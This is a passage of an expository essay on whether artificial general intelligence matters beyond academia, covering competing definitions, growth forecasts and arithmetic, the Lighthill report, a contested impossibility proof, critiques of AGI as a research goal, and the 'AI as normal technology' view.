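# Whether Research on Artificial General Intelligence Matters Beyond Academia

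## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do. For decades almost nobody outside computer science paid attention to the idea, and in the 1990s it was unfashionable even there. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), Musser reported that Ben Goertzel, who kept working on AGI, remembers people treating anyone who talked about real thinking machines as a nutcase.

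Companies are now openly trying to build AGI, and people disagree about what effects it would have. Some regard general AI as a scientific problem whose solution would matter mostly to scientists, while others expect it to change what economies produce, who has work and who holds power. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, published in *Science*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) wrote that the meaning and consequences of AGI had become "more than just an academic dispute over an arcane term", because governments and the largest technology companies were making important decisions based on what they think AGI will entail. Belief in AGI therefore already has practical consequences, but this does not show that AGI itself would have them, since companies can spend a great deal on a wrong forecast.

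### General and narrow AI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to Mark Gubrud, who in 1997 described systems usable in nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, a co-author of the paper, coined the term independently in 2001, and Goertzel used it as the title of a book. Its meaning has never been settled. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) sorts the competing definitions by the values behind them. For an argument about economics, the distinction that matters is between definitions based on economic value and those based on mental ability.

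The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed a similar employment test, which scores progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this wording leaves out physical tasks and uses humans as the standard for generality. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, reading and writing, and long-term memory,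 which add up to an overall score.

The definition of AGI settles part of the dispute. OpenAI's definition makes economic importance a requirement, because a machine must outperform people at most paid work to qualify. A cognitive definition leaves AGI's importance open. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their AGI score does not directly predict automation. They use a separate term, Replacement AI, for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and more affordably than people. A machine could therefore reach 100 per cent on their AGI score and still cost too much to employ. OpenAI's definition also omits price.

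The opposite of AGI is narrow AI, which is built for one task or a small set of tasks. The usual example is AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that can only play Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, cite its rank as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" on a scale from Google DeepMind, where "Virtuoso" means the 99th percentile of skilled adults. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), somebody usually has to reprogram a narrow system when its context or specification changes even a little. By that test, every AI system in practical use was narrow until a few years ago.

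Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, fit neither description well. Developers first train them to predict the next word of a text. That task seems about as narrow as playing Go, but doing it well takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, and the resulting model will attempt almost anything a user can put into words. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language"; he and Peter Norvig had declared in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived. In a *Nature* commentary titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) also answer yes. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees, objecting that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the entire internet or use vast computing power on the simplest query.

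Some of this dispute goes away once we separate how many things a system can do from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is better than any person at arithmetic but can do little else, while the first large language models could attempt many kinds of task but were barely articulate. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) grades generality on five levels, the top three of which are success in several cognitive domains, in most human ones, and in all human ones. The rest of the dispute is mostly about uneven abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, a score of 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, a score of 57 per cent, and both models got zero for storing new long-term memories. Those scores are now out of date, but the accompanying warning still holds: a system that scored 90 per cent overall and zero for memory would function like a person with amnesia, and the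 total score would hide this.

By December 2026 the leading models can do a good deal of expert work, but their abilities are uneven. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September and which newer models have since overtaken. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the goals and workings of an unfamiliar environment without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company,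 a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Astra did less well on practical agent tasks, scoring 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The tests differ in difficulty, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the spread fits the uneven profile that Hendrycks and colleagues found in older models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, both took Astra's release as the arrival of AGI. Neither named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists.

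### Whether, how much and how soon

Whether AGI research matters depends on at least three questions: whether research can produce such systems, how much they would change output, jobs and power, and how soon the change would come. People often confuse these questions, so forecasts about different ones can look contradictory.

In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI might add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years. He also cites Epoch AI, a research group that has suggested growth could exceed 20 per cent a year. Few people accept both figures, but one could do so without contradiction, because Epoch's applies once certain preconditions hold, whereas Acemoglu's applies to a set period.

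A simulation by the research organisation RAND compares economic growth in a "Tool World", where AI only ever assists people, with growth in an "Agent World", where AI can replace workers completely. Annual growth is higher in Agent World by 3.8 percentage points on average and by 2.6 at the median, so some runs with very fast growth must be raising the average. RAND assumes that the advanced AI exists, is safe and has been deployed successfully. The result is therefore an upper bound on the economic benefit, and it does not predict when that benefit would arrive.

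*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examines what could happen by 2030 if AI takes over cognitive work at different speeds. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15 per cent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers has no job. The labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, falls from 60 to 45 per cent. The scenarios differ largely because of how fast AI takes over the work.

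Answering one of the questions does not settle the others. Charles Jones, a co-author of those scenarios, says AI is likely "the most transformative technology of the modern era" but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). OpenAI predicts in its charter that AI will affect society broadly before AGI arrives, so research aimed at AGI might matter a great deal even if AGI proved impossible. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that AI able to run sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids or financial systems could come before or after AGI.

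### What "merely academic" can mean

Someone who calls AGI merely academic may mean that nobody can build it. *Generative AI vs. AGI* partly agrees, saying that *arbitrarily* general intelligence is probably impossible with realistic resources. This does not rule out AGI in the ordinary sense, which only has to match human beings, and they are not arbitrarily general either.

The complaint may instead be that nobody needs AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* holds that human cognition is not really general and that AI should specialise, and *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) opposes having AGI as the field's goal at all. The economic part of this complaint is sound up to a point. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves observe that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions in value without general intelligence. But generality can still add value,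 because a specialised system needs someone to build it for each new job, and much paid work consists of odd jobs that nobody would build a system for.

The remaining possibility is that AGI would work but cost too much. A system that drafts contracts as well as a good lawyer would be a scientific triumph, but law firms would have no use for it if the computing and checking cost more than the lawyer's fee. Unlike a proof that AGI is impossible, this objection could stop applying if prices change.

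The distinction matters because different evidence bears on each complaint. Astra's test results count against the claim that general AI is out of reach, but they show little about whether specialised tools would do the job as well, and nothing about cost. Burnell and colleagues make a related point about their own proposed tests of mental ability, saying that predicting economic impact requires evaluating systems on real work in the settings where people will use them.

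### Output, productivity and the arithmetic of growth

Most of the argument about size runs through gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. GDP growth is its yearly percentage rise after adjustment for inflation. Economists also divide output by the work that went into it. Labour productivity is output per hour, and in the United States it grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6 per cent since, according to ITIF's *Will AI be the next growth engine* (2025), from a technology-policy think tank. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Its growth is what remains of output growth after one subtracts the contribution of added inputs:

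TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

If output grows by 2.5 per cent, capital by 3 per cent and hours worked by 0.5 per cent, and labour receives 60 per cent of income, TFP growth is 2.5 − 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 1 per cent. Subtracting the contributions of capital and labour matters for AI because a country can raise its GDP by building data centres before anyone gets more done with them. Economists who use this measure still disagree about AI's effect on TFP. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two papers from 2024, one by Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, that put different inputs into the same formula and reached very different conclusions.

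A 2026 column in the International Monetary Fund's magazine argues that GDP figures overstate AI's immediate contribution because they include enormous capital outlays. It adds that the figures understate AI's broader impact because they miss productivity gains that spill over to the rest of the economy.

Growth rates are also easy to misjudge because growth compounds. Something that grows at an annual rate g is (1 + g)^t times its original size after t years, and it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

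| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 7% | 10 | 2.8 times | 7.6 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

The economists Moll and Imas (2026) note in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that current growth is about 2 per cent a year, a rate at which income doubles in 35 years. They recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate required. Even doubling income in that time, which sounds like a cautious guess, takes 4.7 per cent a year, more than double the present rate. A tenfold increase takes 16.6 per cent. Because growth would not jump overnight, it would have to exceed these rates in later years to reach the same level of income.

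The table also helps compare forecasts given in different units. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes a debate in which Acemoglu expects AI to raise US GDP by less than 2 per cent over ten years, while others think growth above 30 per cent a year is plausible. Acemoglu's figure is a ten-year total, equivalent to less than 0.2 percentage points a year. Growth of 30 per cent a year for ten years would multiply output almost fourteenfold.

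Explosive growth means growth at about ten times today's rate or faster. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, sets the threshold at 30 per cent a year for world output. He also observes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, even as electricity, the car and the computer arrived, but that world growth has sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years. One point of disagreement is which of these records is the better guide to future growth.

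### Four positions

Some people see general AI as a scientific question and think that building it would teach us about intelligence but change little in practice, whether because it is out of reach, unnecessary or too expensive. Others see AI as an ordinary technology and expect real effects, but over decades, because firms and institutions change their habits slowly. A third group expects a transformation. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), for example, argue that AI able to substitute broadly for human labour could plausibly speed up economic growth about tenfold. A fourth group expects large gains that come late. Moll and Imas, for example, think the explosion in capabilities has already begun, but that growth above 10 per cent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

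## The case that general AI is a scientific question, not a practical one

The best-known argument that general AI has little practical value is in the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by the applied mathematician James Lighthill. Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests to fund AI and wanted an outsider's opinion. Lighthill, an expert on fluid flow, spent two months reading the literature and questioning researchers. He approved of advanced automation, which aimed to replace people in specific tasks such as recognising printed characters or assembling products, and of using computers to model the brain and nervous system. He thought much less of what he called building robots. By robots he meant any programs or devices that mimicked human abilities without being designed to do useful work, including programs that played chess or stacked imaginary blocks on a table.

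Researchers justified these robots by arguing that work on them would uncover general principles of intelligence, which would help both engineers and brain scientists. Lighthill thought this effort had failed. In 25 years, he found, programs had succeeded only when people built in a great deal of knowledge about one subject. DENDRAL, for example, could infer the structure of a molecule from mass-spectrometer readings because its makers had carefully studied how the two relate. Chess programs played like good club players, mostly because people had supplied them with a formula for scoring positions. Programs meant to solve any kind of problem did badly on actual problems. A general-purpose program, the field's long-term goal, seemed to him "as remote as ever".

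Lighthill's main explanation was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine the items in a program's knowledge base grows far faster than the number of items. If a typical chess position allows 30 moves, a program that searches four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, faces 30^4, or 810,000, sequences. Searching ten moves ahead means about 590 trillion. Faster computers hardly help, since a machine a thousand times as fast can search only about two moves further. Human knowledge does help, because a program can use it to rule out possibilities, but knowledge of chess doesn't help a program solve problems in chemistry.

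If Lighthill was right, generality has no commercial value, because every useful application needs its own store of knowledge. A company that wants to automate a task should therefore hire people who understand that task. He also insisted on comparing AI with ordinary engineering, where the standard was high. The regulator had accepted that a conventional automatic landing system for aircraft had a failure rate below one in ten million. He predicted that AI would split up over the following 25 years, as the automation work joined engineering and the brain models joined psychology and neurobiology.

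The researchers who answered Lighthill mostly defended general AI as science. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, whose reply appeared alongside Lighthill's survey, described the disputed work as basic research into the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", agreed in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He thought the field's main scientific business was to study information and problem solving independently of applications and of how brains do it. He granted that its practical contributions had been mostly peripheral to its central ideas. The programming language LISP, for instance, came out of AI research and proved useful in physics, but there was nothing especially intelligent about it. So in 1973 both sides largely accepted that general AI was a scientific pursuit but disagreed about whether the science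 was worth funding.

McCarthy did make one argument for the practical value of generality. The landing system worked because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position and somebody had guaranteed a clear runway. A system that had to find a dirt strip by sight and avoid the cows and potholes on it would need AI. Conventional automation works where people have made the surroundings predictable, but a lot of paid work happens in surroundings that are not predictable. General AI would therefore have an economic use if somebody could build it. In 1973 nobody could, and the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade after Lighthill's report.

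### The turn to narrow systems

Lighthill refused to speculate beyond 2000, and his forecast held up fairly well until then. Expert systems, which applied AI to a single field such as medical diagnosis or mineral prospecting, became popular in the 1980s, as American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* recounts. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using fast search and a scoring formula tuned for chess, but it could do nothing else. Lighthill was too gloomy about some narrow tasks. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach, yet by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. Those systems were also narrow, so they did not count against his view of general AI.

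Researchers had good reasons to specialise. A narrow task usually comes with a score, so a researcher can show that this year's program beats last year's, and a customer can judge whether it is worth buying. Nobody knew how to score progress towards general intelligence. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nils Nilsson (1995) described a shift from general-purpose programs to "performance programs", which were highly competent in one limited area. He expected the field to return to programs with broad, humanlike competence, which would use the specialised ones as tools. Today's AI agents work roughly like this when a language model uses a calculator or a search engine.

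Nilsson returned to the subject in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), which proposed the employment test. Engineers could try to pass that test by building a special system for every job, but Nilsson wanted them to build a single educable system that starts with limited abilities and can learn any of thousands of jobs. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* presents another well-known test, making coffee in any randomly chosen home, as a special case of Nilsson's. A coffee machine can make good coffee but would fail this test because it cannot find the cups in an unfamiliar kitchen.

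Nilsson proposed a system that learns jobs as an employee does. Its development cost would be spread over all of those jobs, including odd jobs, which reverses Lighthill's economic argument. But this only shows that general AI would be valuable if someone could build it and run it cheaply. Nilsson had no method for this, and few researchers followed him.

Twelve years later, little had changed. Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017), in *Toward the Starting Line*, wrote that only "a small set of idealists" kept the dream of AGI going, and that the few conferences and journals on the subject were niche and rather philosophical. Although they were sympathetic to the goal, they thought mainstream AI had succeeded because it scaled down its ambitions. They saw no need to panic, and they thought steady mainstream progress could not lead to AGI without a conceptual leap.

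In the same year, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all of today's large language models. They had developed it for machine translation, the field Lighthill had singled out for its most notorious disappointments. The transformer may or may not have been the leap that Alpcan and colleagues were waiting for, but it came from mainstream work on a narrow problem, not from the AGI conferences.

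### An attempted proof that learning cannot produce AGI

Lighthill argued from experience, which later experience could overturn. A mathematical proof would be harder to overturn. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable. This means that as the situations involved become more complex, the time and data required grow so fast that no real project could finish.

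They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real company. Her data contain no errors, she can draw as many samples as she likes, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each sample pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it, and the samples come from a probability distribution D. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, for which

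Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set that people might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. The margin can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d. Suppose that in each situation, 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like. Guessing then succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and a program that succeeded 1.1 per cent of the time might pass. Dr Ingenia also does not have to find such a program every time she tries.

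Van Rooij and colleagues prove their result by contradiction, using a second problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a collection of strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short, efficient program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved this problem intractable.

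1. Suppose that some fast method can solve AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples, repeat the whole process several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, there is none.

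The fast method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like only because people test it too gently. The paper argues for keeping AI as a theoretical tool. A psychologist can describe a mental ability as a computational problem and ask whether any brain could solve it in a realistic time. If the answer is no, the theory needs revising. This doesn't require building a mind, and the paper rejects the belief that building one is enough to explain it, which it calls "makeism". This is about as pure a version of the scientific view as one can find, because it holds that AI is useful for understanding thought but hopeless as an engineering project.

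Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in step 2 above. D starts as the distribution of human behaviour, but step 2 works only if the learning method can handle any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on arbitrary strings of digits. It would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

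The difference matters because human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and people seldom produce strings of words with no syntax. A cryptographic hash function, by contrast, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can learn the pattern from examples. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are unlearnable. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues confirms that such functions exist, but it does not show that human behaviour is one of them.

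Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out tasks machines have already learned. The mathematics does not change if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they depict. The proof would then imply that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks learned to do well in 2012, or to tell bright images from dark ones.

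One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, so perhaps some of their behaviour really is unlearnable. Guerzhoy accepts that extreme cases exist. No machine could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but nobody would count that as a failure of AGI. A proper repair would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour and would have to account for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. The networks that first mastered ImageNet did so partly because their design suits natural images, and a design that suits human behaviour may or may not exist. Guerzhoy claims only that whether machines can learn to be human-like is still an open question.

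His objection defeats the proof as it stands. Even a sound version would matter more to psychologists than to employers, because the theorem concerns machines that behave like people. Lighthill's landing system outperformed human pilots without imitating them. Similarly, a machine that drafts sound contracts in a way no lawyer would recognise may replace lawyers in that work, even if it is a poor model of how they think.

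### The case against AGI as a research goal

One can also think that AGI is achievable but a bad goal. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take this position in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, which describes six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals. They think talk of AGI worsens all six.

Three of the traps concern the meaning of AGI. The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the same word for different goals and assume they agree. "Supercharging bad science" happens when a goal is too vague to test. Some researchers, for example, took a model's ability to link objects with their surroundings as evidence of "imagination" without asking whether it matched human imagination. "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating the definition of intelligence as a technical matter when it depends on judgements about which abilities are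 worth having.

The other three concern how the field picks its goals. In a "goal lottery", money, fashion or luck determines those goals, as when researchers chase top scores on benchmarks that are weak evidence of performance in real use. "Generality debt" is named after technical debt, the programmer's term for shortcuts that cause more work later. Researchers call a system general and so put off deciding what it should do and for whom. "Normalized exclusion" means leaving out the communities and academic disciplines that the systems affect. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite here a reported 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. This criterion is very different from the definition in OpenAI's charter, and it gives most people no say in what the technology is for.

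They propose replacing the single goal with many specific ones and letting more people help choose them. They admit they can't rule out that a better definition of AGI would solve the problem, but they argue that people like AGI as a goal largely because it unifies the field, and they don't think the field should be unified.

The complaint about vagueness is strong, since company leaders have announced the arrival of AGI without naming a definition or a test. The argument about generality debt is weaker. The makers of a general tool often cannot know what people will use it for, and insisting that they decide in advance would rule out some of the best uses. One of the paper's own examples of the goal lottery also counts against its case. For decades the field neglected neural networks for reasons that turned out to be mistaken, and the neglect might have lasted longer if funders had supported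 only goals that most experts considered well justified. Pluralism would have protected neural networks, but it would also protect AGI as one goal among many. The whole argument is about what researchers should aim for, and it gives no reason to think that AGI would have little practical effect. Part of the paper's urgency comes from the billions of people whom AI products already affect.

Many researchers shared at least some of these doubts. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published a report that included a survey of 475 researchers. Of these, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Scaling up roughly means using bigger models, more data and more computing power. Someone could doubt that this method will work and still expect AGI to arrive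 soon by another route.

Developers have since changed the method as well as the scale. They train models to reason at length before answering, reward them for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, and run them with software that keeps notes and operates other programs. The first models of this kind came out a few months before AAAI published the survey, so it is unclear whether the respondents counted them as a current approach. These additions can improve results a lot, as when software that preserved GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between requests raised its ARC-AGI-3 score.

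The sceptical majority can therefore say that scaling alone did not produce these results, and nobody can check, because no leading laboratory relies on scaling alone. But the methods the laboratories have added build on the same large language models, and the combination now does expert mathematics. Anyone who took the survey to mean that this line of research would soon stop making progress was wrong.

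### What the AGI laboratories came to sell

For some years, companies that set out to build general AI produced interesting papers and not much else, which is roughly what one would expect if it were only a scientific question. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it to solve other problems. Google bought the company in 2014. DeepMind became famous for programs that learned to play Atari video games and Go, and later for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory whose founders said they wanted to be free of the need to make money. Its early projects included a team of programs that played the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's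 Cube, much like the robots Lighthill had described 45 years earlier, which mostly played games and did puzzles.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind now make products for the mass market, though both still say they are working towards AGI. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019, began selling access to its language model GPT-3 in 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million users two months later. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. The combined group builds Gemini, which Google has put into its search engine, email and phones.

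This is strong evidence that *pursuing* general AI has practical effects, but weaker evidence about AGI itself. Companies can sell a popular product at a loss, and a chatbot could be useful for reasons that have little to do with how close it is to general intelligence. It is also debatable whether the goal of AGI led to these products or the laboratories just happened to be working in the field when language models started to work.

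The argument for pursuing general intelligence as a goal is mainly about who was willing to pay for very large models. Google's researchers invented the transformer, but Google first used it mostly to improve translation and search. OpenAI trained its models on general text and kept making them larger, without a particular product in mind. In 2020 a team there published measurements showing that a language model's errors fall smoothly as the model, its data and its computing power grow, which made a very large model look like a reasonable investment. A company that only wanted better translation would have had much less reason to make that investment than people who expected it to lead to general intelligence.

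The goal of AGI also led OpenAI and DeepMind to work on video games and robot hands, which produced nothing comparable to ChatGPT. DeepMind had been pursuing AGI for longer than OpenAI, yet OpenAI was first with a popular chatbot. Most of the ingredients came from people with other purposes. Translation researchers designed the transformer, chip makers developed the processors to run video games, and the public wrote the text. Google had a conversational language model, LaMDA, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Something similar would probably have reached the public without any laboratory devoted to AGI, though perhaps some years later. Most of the credit for the products therefore belongs to the scaling of language models, although the goal of AGI persuaded people to fund that scaling before anyone knew what products would result.

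Lighthill's main finding, that programs succeed when they contain a lot of detailed knowledge about their subject, holds up better than the conclusion he drew from it. Large language models do contain such knowledge. He assumed that people would have to enter it one subject at a time, but language models learn thousands of subjects at once from text. A firm can therefore adapt one general model to translation, contracts or computer code, where it would once have needed three separate systems. However, much of what people know at work, such as which supplier always sends the wrong invoice, is never written down, so a general model has to learn it on the job or be told.

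## The case that AI is an ordinary technology with slow effects

A laboratory can finish an AI model long before employers benefit much from it, because the model still has to fit into the way each workplace operates. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this delay central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to transform economies and societies, but over decades, as electricity did. They reject the view of AI as a separate species that may soon become superintelligent.

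The word "normal" misled many readers. Five months later, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they had not meant "mundane", and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, compares AI in scale to the Industrial Revolution and adds, "We're not AI skeptics." So Narayanan's disagreement with people who expect explosive growth is largely about speed.

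### Four stages, four speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. In slides for another talk, Narayanan gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it and some limits on its speed.

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
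|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | The last steps to a usable product; unreliable performance |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms; changing laws and norms |

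An uplift study gives some people a tool and compares them with people who don't have it. The stages need separate measures because success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. For example, AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

A law firm would also want to know how reliable the system is. Suppose an agent succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If it always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of tasks, the firm can give it those tasks and keep the rest. If it has a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task, somebody has to check all its work. Narayanan and his team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, he points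 out that AI tools for writing research reports have been more useful than shopping agents, because writing a report involves no costly actions in the real world.

People also need time to find uses for a product. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of work hours. Adaptation often takes even longer because many people have to agree to it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century despite the enormous costs of not modernising.

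A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. If a hospital needs eight years to test a system, retrain its staff and change its procedures, then inventing the system a year earlier brings the benefits forward by a year at most. Hospitals, banks and farms also go through the later stages at different times, so the effects of a sudden jump in capability would reach the economy gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't expect any level of capability to have sudden effects.

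It also means a new model is poor evidence for or against their view. Interest in the essay surged when GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. They called this reaction strange, because they had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. By the same reasoning, GPT-6 Astra's test scores don't refute their view. Rapid reorganisation in heavily regulated fields such as medicine would be much better evidence against it.

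### Why declaring AGI would change little

In another 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The scientists of the Manhattan Project could not have doubted that their bomb worked, and its use helped to end a war. They argue that the arrival of AGI would be neither obvious nor immediately important.

They imagine a much better version of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that could search the web and use software tools while it reasoned. This version could find any web page and run any code. It would be superhuman at chess, because it could download a chess program, and it might meet several definitions of AGI. But it still could not learn new skills from experience without further training, and it would probably fail badly at many real jobs.

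OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work, has a different problem because it depends on how people use AI as well as what AI can do. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. Narayanan and Kapoor think society shouldn't and won't, so AI could not do the whole job however capable it became. Nobody could therefore confirm that a system met the definition until it was already in wide use.

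They conclude that a company's declaration of AGI has no implications for businesses, developers or policymakers. This seems right for most businesses. When the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI took Astra's release as the arrival of AGI, hospitals and banks had no new reason to reorganise. But a declaration could lead investors to move a lot of money before it changed much about how people work, because the value of AI companies may partly depend on their promises to deliver AGI, as the same essay says.

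Narayanan has since separated four ideas that people often treat as one: AI that improves itself, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argues that none of them implies any of the others. He agrees that AGI is already here in one sense, because existing AI could transform the economy. For that to happen, people would have to make AI more reliable, connect it to existing systems, supply it with the unwritten knowledge of each profession and change the regulations that forbid its use. He expects this to take a couple of decades, and thinks it would happen even if models stopped improving. Even self-improving AI would not remove the need for clinical trials, which often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years.

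This forecast depends on how fast institutions change, and Narayanan and Kapoor are trying to make them change faster. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit organisation to study such bottlenecks. They write that pointing to slow clinical trials should be the start of the analysis, and that the next step is to ask how to make drug testing faster. If such reforms succeed, AI's effects could arrive sooner than the precedents suggest.

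### How factories adopted electricity

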